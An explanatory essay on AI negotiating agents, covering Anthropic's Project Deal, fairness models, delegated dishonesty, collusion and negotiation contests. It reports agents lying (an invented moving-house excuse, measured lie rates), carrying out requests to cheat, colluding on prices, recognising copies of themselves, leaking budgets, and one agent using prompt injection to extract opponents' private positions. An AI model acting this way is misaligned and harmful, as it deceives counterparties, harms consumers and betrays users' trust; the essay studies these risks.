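Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested full delegation with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, the company set up a marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking their users for advice or approval.

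Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed or which run would count. Only after a survey did they learn that one of the all-Opus runs counted, and they then met to exchange the goods.

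In that run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents also made some odd choices, such as getting one employee the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Opus, the stronger model, got better results in the mixed runs. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer bought a broken folding bike from the same seller for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but this difference was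 just short of statistical significance. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities, because agents chose which deals to make.

People hardly noticed the difference. Those with Opus and those with Haiku rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06, and their satisfaction didn't differ significantly either. In the survey, participants ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. People may therefore have noticed a little, but many with the weaker agent were content with it.

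Baarslag and his co-authors treat trust as something an agent earns by representing its user well and loses when the user notices a drop in performance. Project Deal poses a serious problem for this theory, because representation got worse and satisfaction barely changed. Showing users a range of outcomes would not have helped much, because a seller who is told her bike will sell for between $30 and $70 has no reason to complain about $38. She would need to know what another agent would have got for it. Independent tests of agents, or a marketplace that publishes prices for similar goods, could provide that comparison.

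The experiment also raises doubts about how much control people gain by instructing their agents. Some participants asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. The model behind the agent mattered more than the instructions, and participants could not choose it.

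The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they may have been unusually trusting. The market also wasn't especially competitive. Companies with more to gain could design agents to exploit weaker ones, and the gap might then be much larger than a few dollars.

### Open to the user, unpredictable to the opponent

Earlier work asked for predictable agents. Baarslag and his co-authors ask for transparency instead, because an agent that is predictable to its user may also be predictable to its opponent, which "can be disastrous". They consider unpredictable behaviour desirable as a tactic, and the user does not need to know the agent's next move, provided that the agent explains the likely results and risks.

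An agent's unpredictability can protect the buyer it represents from a seller who has worked out its strategy. For example, a buyer's agent offers €900 for a bicycle but is willing to pay €1,000, and the seller would accept €700. If the seller knows that the agent always gives in, she can hold out for €1,000 and gain €300 instead of €200. If the agent walks away one time in three when she holds out, her expected gain from doing so falls to €200, so she gains nothing by waiting.

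When a buyer's offers are unpredictable, the seller can't tell whether a refusal reflects the buyer's real limit or a random tactic, so she may misjudge it and lose a sale that both sides wanted. Random concessions can also hide what the buyer cares about, making it harder for the seller's program to discover a trade like the one between price and delivery. The buyer then loses too, which weakens Baarslag's main argument for automated negotiation.

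An agent should probably be open about its user's priorities but keep its limits hard to predict. It could truthfully reveal that price matters more than delivery without revealing the most it would pay. The 2017 paper does not make this distinction, but it does say that autonomous negotiators need acceptance from their counterparties as much as from their users. Suppliers who find an agent baffling may stop dealing with it.

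### Which deal is fair

Finding an efficient deal doesn't settle how to divide the gains. Baarslag and his co-authors describe three principles people use to allocate things, with organ donation as their example. Equity allocates according to ability, effort or merit; equality treats everyone the same; and need gives priority to those who need something most, such as for medical reasons. Negotiators often disagree about which principle to apply.

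Suppose two neighbours share 10 kilowatt-hours from a battery. One paid three-quarters of its cost, and the other depends on medical equipment at home. An equity rule splits the energy 7.5 to 2.5, an equality rule gives each neighbour 5, and a need rule gives more to the one with the equipment. If both always want more energy, all three splits are Pareto-efficient, so a better search algorithm can't determine which to use.

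The 2017 paper suggests including fairness in the utility function, as the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt have done. In the simplest version of their model, a person who gets *x* while the other party gets *y* has the utility

*x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. If someone with an α of 0.5 is offered €20 out of €100, the offer is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60, or −10, and they will refuse it even though refusing leaves them with nothing. An agent without the α term would accept and leave its user feeling cheated. But the formula measures fairness only as equality, so it would count the 7.5 to 2.5 split as unfair whoever had paid for the battery.

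Most people find some exchanges morally repugnant, such as trading bodily organs for money. Mixing material benefits with sacred values can make an agreement much worse than the sum of its parts. An additive utility function can't represent this, because more money always improves the score. An agent using one might offer cash to save a failing negotiation and cause it to collapse. A firm prohibition set by the user would be safer than adding another weight to the function.

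Fairness is still a question when neighbours trade favours over time without using money. Baarslag and his co-authors consider virtual currencies for these trades, and ask how much each agent should have at the start and what happens when one runs out. They also suggest making the process more transparent, which would at least let people see which principle an agent had applied.

### Lying for a client

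Baarslag and his co-authors end their 2017 paper by asking whether an agent should lie for its user. They note that people may care less about fairness and ethics when they negotiate through another person. They also write that human lawyers may ethically lie for their clients, and that people expect this to some extent. That claim is too broad, because the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, though the rules ordinarily don't count statements about what settlement a client would accept as statements of material fact. Baarslag and his co-authors suspect that people will call for ethical agents in general but abandon the ideal when it costs them money.

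They answer that users should take responsibility for both the agent's objectives and its principles, meaning what it should achieve and how. This prevents a user from blaming the software for a lie she asked for and gives her a reason to understand what the agent does. It works less well for lies that nobody requested. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Its user had set no goal or principle that called for this excuse, so the developer seems more responsible for it.

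Experiments can partly answer whether agents make people more or less honest. The 2017 paper cites some reassuring evidence from an experiment in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch. Gratch is also one of Baarslag's co-authors. The 194 participants divided 20 lottery tickets between themselves and someone else. They offered 7.1 tickets on average when they programmed an agent to make the offer, compared with 6.3 when they made it directly. But they offered less when an agent represented the other person (6.3 tickets instead of 7.1). If both sides use agents, the two effects roughly cancel out.

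*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four further studies in which people also made fairer decisions through agents. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2020) asked people which tactics they would endorse, including lying and emotional manipulation. However, people approved of deception more when programming an agent than when describing their own tactics, especially if they had little negotiating experience. In another study in the same paper, participants set their agent's tactics, negotiated once with someone else's agent and could then change the settings. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to let their agent lie.

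A few ruthless agents could make the rest of a market less honest. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers' warning that agents which avoid deception could leave users unsatisfied and hold back adoption. User trust and honesty towards others can evidently conflict. In *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, Gratch (2023) warned that people may act less ethically when they act through AI.

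The largest body of evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). In the first two studies, people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they had a reason to cheat. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to 75% when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, to about 50% when they chose the data to train it, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial probably exaggerates the drop, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating.

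This finding matters for negotiation because a conventional negotiating agent works much like the dial. The user supplies a utility function and the agent maximises it, without anyone having to mention lying. Requiring users to state which tactics are permitted would make the choice of whether to allow lying explicit. The results suggest this would reduce dishonesty but not eliminate it, since a quarter of the people who had to spell out the rules still cheated.

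People who gave written instructions asked for about as much cheating as people who set explicit rules. In the die-roll task, people were not significantly more likely to ask AI agents to cheat than to ask human agents. But according to Köbis and colleagues, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. AI agents carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. Delegating to software can remove the check that a reluctant human representative places on a dishonest client.

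The study tested four models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Neither task involved bargaining, where some concealment is normal and an opponent can respond. The behavioural economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved, told *Scientific American* that the research was "well executed".

Adding a flat ban on the specific form of cheating to the user's instructions worked better than general reminders about honesty. Köbis told the magazine that writing such a ban for every possible misuse would be impractical. It should be easier for a negotiation platform, which could forbid all agents from inventing rival offers or deadlines. The platform would then share the responsibility for principles that Baarslag and his co-authors assign to the user.

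## What may go wrong when agents bargain with each other, and how to test it

When both sides of a deal use agents, their users may not see the exchange until it is over. Baarslag expects agents to bargain with each other, but in November 2024 he told Michael Dumiak of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that letting them "run completely wild" needs more research. In Dumiak's article, which Griffin (2025) republished in *AI bots are increasingly negotiating with one another and they know it*, Baarslag mentions the risks of strange deals, leaks of company data, and collusion that nobody programmed. Few companies wanted deals between agents at the time. Pactum had defined an interface for negotiations between machines but had not yet used it.

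### Strange deals and leaked secrets

Baarslag once let two AIs negotiate where to go for dinner. One wanted pizza and the other wanted sushi, so they agreed to put sushi on a pizza. He told the magazine that this kind of creativity could have strange results once agents can also place the order.

If one user's favourite dish is sushi, the other's is pizza, and each agent scores a dinner only by whether it includes its user's favourite, sushi pizza gets full marks from both, although most people would rather have either dish alone. Better bargaining would not fix this, just as it would not fix an agent that has its user's weights wrong. Conventional agents choose from a fixed list of deals, which rules out sushi pizza but also any good deal their designers left off. LLM agents have no such list. Dorota Owczarek, a product manager at the software company Nexocode, told *Spectrum* that they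 might promise terms outside the agreed limits, and that safeguards should flag such offers for a person to check. Flagging them is easier for a company with written purchasing rules than for two friends choosing a restaurant.

Baarslag worries that agents that draw on a company's internal data may leak it when they meet another AI. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes a real example, in which a high-scoring negotiator called Inject+Voss used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. Prompt injection means sending text that the receiving model treats as an instruction. Other agents reveal private information without being tricked, such as one built on GPT-5.5 that disclosed its user's rental budget.

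An agent that exchanges only numerical offers cannot state its budget outright, although its offers still reveal something about it. One way to protect an LLM agent would be to keep its reservation value in a separate program that only approves or rejects proposed deals. The language model would never see the reservation value, so it could not disclose it.

### Agents that recognise each other

To explain collusion, Baarslag recalled an old software contest based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which some agents could recognise each other. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

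The *Spectrum* article links his remark to the University of Southampton, whose team won a contest marking the 20th anniversary of Robert Axelrod's tournament for this game. The organisers had changed Axelrod's rules so that moves sometimes went wrong at random and each researcher could enter several players (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006). *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains that the Southampton players opened each match with a pre-arranged sequence of moves, which let them recognise their teammates and coordinate their play. Team member Nick Jennings says in the University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* that this approach beat the standard strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

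Baarslag said that such "fingerprints" could lead to price signalling or collusion without anyone programming it. The contest does not show this, because the Southampton team programmed its agents to recognise each other and collude. The contest is still a useful warning about markets where thousands of users rely on the same few models, since their agents resemble a team from a single developer.

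More recent evidence is closer to what he fears. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with and without telling them how similar they were to the other player. When they weren't told, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they were told, six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and stopped cooperating above that.

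The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. Suppose both players are cooperating and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same change with probability *b*, defecting brings 1 point with probability *b* and 5 points otherwise, or 5 − 4*b* on average. Cooperating brings 3 points, so defecting brings no more than cooperating once *b* reaches 0.5.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a dishonest opponent could exploit this by claiming to be similar. However, the researchers gave the models the scores, so the experiment does not show that agents would recognise each other from their messages alone.

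### Prices that drift upwards

Unlike cooperation between the two players in this game, cooperation between two sellers harms others, because their customers pay more. Researchers already knew that pricing programs could learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), summarizing work by Fish and colleagues, explains that these programs often needed long training. Fish and colleagues found that LLM agents also collude, without being told to.

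Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a simple model to explain when collusion lasts. Two sellers keep their prices high until one undercuts the other, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Suppose each seller earns 10 per period at the high price and 8 at the competitive price, and a seller that undercuts earns 14 in that period. If a seller values each period at δ times the previous one, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 14 + 8δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is better only if δ is at least 2/3. A seller less patient than this will undercut even if its rival is patient.

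They tested this with sellers built on the model DeepSeek-R1, which could see past prices but did not talk to each other.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient LLM agent and a trial-and-error learner | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
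| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience, data or type of algorithm, or when there were many of them. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Agents also colluded less when explicitly instructed not to, so a platform could reduce collusion somewhat by requiring such instructions.

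Companies are more likely to tune their agents for profit, which could make matters worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatic tuning for profit made collusion more stable, and the tuned agents kept colluding in markets new to them. This is good evidence for Baarslag's claim that collusion can emerge without anyone intending it. But the sellers in these experiments post prices. A buyer's agent that bargains with several suppliers might break up their collusion by offering one of them a large order.

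### What the negotiating agents competition measures

Baarslag co-founded the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, through which he has long studied agents that bargain with each other. In its classic league, entrants write an agent that makes and answers offers. The organisers supply the scenarios, the deadline and a utility function for each side, and neither agent has access to the other's function. Each agent negotiates with many opponents, and its score is its average utility.

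A score like this depends on who else takes part. Suppose a stubborn agent gets 0.9 from opponents that give in and nothing from the others, while a flexible agent gets 0.6 from everyone. The stubborn agent scores higher if more than two-thirds of its opponents give in. This fits the results of the 2011 contest, which Baarslag and colleagues analysed in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2013. The most adaptive agents did well against a wide range of opponents but did not necessarily win.

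The competition's agents have also improved against people. In the BBC's *Like a good deal?*, Baarslag says that people "really easily outperformed" the agents in the first years. By the time of the BBC piece, the event had more than 100 participants in five leagues, including one on managing a factory's supplies and one on Werewolf, a party game about spotting liars.

Fixed utilities let the organisers measure exactly how good a deal is, and structured offers make it clear what each side agreed to. But these simplifications remove much of what worries Baarslag about agents in the real world. In the classic league, an agent can't misunderstand its user, invent a dish, lie about a rival offer or reveal a secret in conversation. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would avoid these failures in the real world.

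### The Concordia Contest

The 2024 Concordia Contest covered much of what was missing. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, and Baarslag is one of the paper's 18 main authors. In mixed-motive scenarios, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In each of the contest's five settings, the agents described in plain language what they wanted to do, and a language model acting as game master decided what happened.

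| Setting | What the agents must do |
|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants agree on the price of fruit |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed |
| Labor collective action | Workers choose between striking together and earning a day's wage |
| State formation | Elders of two villages form an alliance against raiders and keep their own villagers on side |
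| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |

Teams supplied only the code around the language model, such as the agent's memory and the questions put to the model before the agent acted. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team could not win by paying for a better one. Teams knew the five settings of the final scenarios but not the places, characters or opponents their agents would meet.

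The organisers tested each agent both in the majority and in the minority. In a strike, for example, most of the workers might run the entrant's code while one or two follow a different strategy, which tests whether cooperation survives when a few don't join in. In the minority case, a single copy of the agent joins a group with its own habits and has to work out how to fit in. Most scenarios rewarded agents only if they found gains for everyone, so an agent's own score also measured its ability to cooperate.

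The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, which means recognising and punishing those who don't cooperate. The best agents outdid the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

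The winner tried to find common ground between the others while still seeking its own profit. It had been fourth in the first round, while the first-round leader came last in the final under the same rating system. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, as in the older competition. Two entries that tried a version of Baarslag's fingerprints ranked below the baseline. Sherlock looked for potential colluders, and Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself to cooperate with them.

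The low scores may reflect the weaknesses of Gemma 2 more than those of LLM agents in general. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and that they tested no other. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so they may have tailored the agents too closely to those scenarios. There were only 14 hidden scenarios, all in text.

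### How newer models bargain

Newer models can match trained people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 bargain with business students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American university. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the gains and the students 40%. The students always played the seller, so the roles may explain part of the gap. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with seven issues, the students took 54%. This advantage was not significant, even though they had just been coached on this type of case.

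In another job negotiation, pairs of students averaged 0.87 for their total joint gains. GPT-5 scored 0.96 when it played both sides, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.75. Extra code that tracked what the other side wanted and planned each round raised the scores of Claude and Gemini to about the students' level but made little difference to GPT-5. The code around a model, which was all that Concordia entrants could change, therefore seems to matter less as models improve.

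Better bargainers were not consistently more honest. The lie rate was 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. It was often higher when price was the only issue, rising from 6% to 47% for o4-mini-high. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in such talks most arguments rest on claims nobody can check, such as costs or outside offers. Agents that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the gains, which gives users a reason to prefer them.

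Some models also bargain badly when they know what the other side wants. Cosentino and colleagues simulated car sales with Qwen3-235B and gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average utility fell from 0.45 to 0.40, and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The sellers understood what the buyers wanted but gave it to them without asking for enough in return. Making both agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the deals more efficient. When both agents had a list of the other's priorities, this step increased the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

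### Mathematics, training or contracts

Baarslag thinks the older field can help here. In CWI's *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Analysis*, he says he wants to "act as a bridge between Mathematics and Cooperative AI". *The Math of the Deal*, CWI's announcement of his inaugural lecture in Eindhoven on 17 September 2026, says he would argue that AI systems need mathematical models to make their decisions "with each other and on our behalf" understandable. The models it names are Pandora's rule, optimal stopping and the College Problem, which is about choosing where to apply when each application costs something and you can attend only one college.

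Optimal stopping is one way an agent could make decisions that its user can understand. Suppose an agent will receive up to three offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and can't return to an offer it has refused. It should accept any final offer, which is worth 0.5 on average. It should therefore accept the second offer only if it is worth more than 0.5, which makes waiting for the second offer worth 0.625 on average. If the first offer is worth 0.6, the agent should refuse it and can tell its user that waiting is worth more on average. This explanation may be wrong in a real negotiation, because it assumes that offers are random and a real opponent doesn't choose them at random.

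GPT-5 held its own against trained students without a separate program to calculate its offers. Training can also correct specific faults, as it did for the small model that learned to protect its user's secrets. Many people would conclude that a good general language model makes mathematical methods unnecessary. These results are strong evidence about the quality of deals, but they don't show whether a user could understand or check the agent's decisions, which is what Baarslag's claim is about. Researchers also still need the mathematics for testing, since they can only say that GPT-5 created more value because they gave every deal a number.

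There is less evidence that adding formal rules to LLM agents improves their deals. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) combined structured offers with a program that checked each message before the other side saw it. All negotiations then succeeded, compared with about 97% for one model and 93% for the other in free conversation. With 30 negotiations per condition, those differences amount to one negotiation and two negotiations. They also ran an auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy. One model always bid exactly what the item was worth to it, but the other did so only 3% of the time, so good rules do not guarantee that agents will follow the theory behind them.

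Contracts are another alternative, because they change what agents gain from cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 3 points. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 2 points instead of 5, less than the 3 for cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 for defecting too. So each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

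In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports on six language models that made more than 50,000 decisions in games of this kind. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models scored 0.07 without help, 0.59 when they met the same partner repeatedly and 0.80 with contracts. They scored 0.70 when a mediator chose for them, but only 0.32 at best when they were shown a partner's past behaviour. Recent models defected in single rounds whether or not they reasoned first, so greater capability alone doesn't seem to produce cooperation.

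These results support contracts more than they support general training. They also fit part of Baarslag's argument, because someone has to calculate a payment large enough to change the players' choice. The agents only have to understand the contract; they don't need a mathematical model of bargaining. But contracts work only if someone can observe what each agent did and enforce the payment, which is easier in a game than in a long relationship with a supplier. Two sellers could also use a contract to fine whichever of them lowers its price. Tewolde and his colleagues are now studying whether such mechanisms can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against others.
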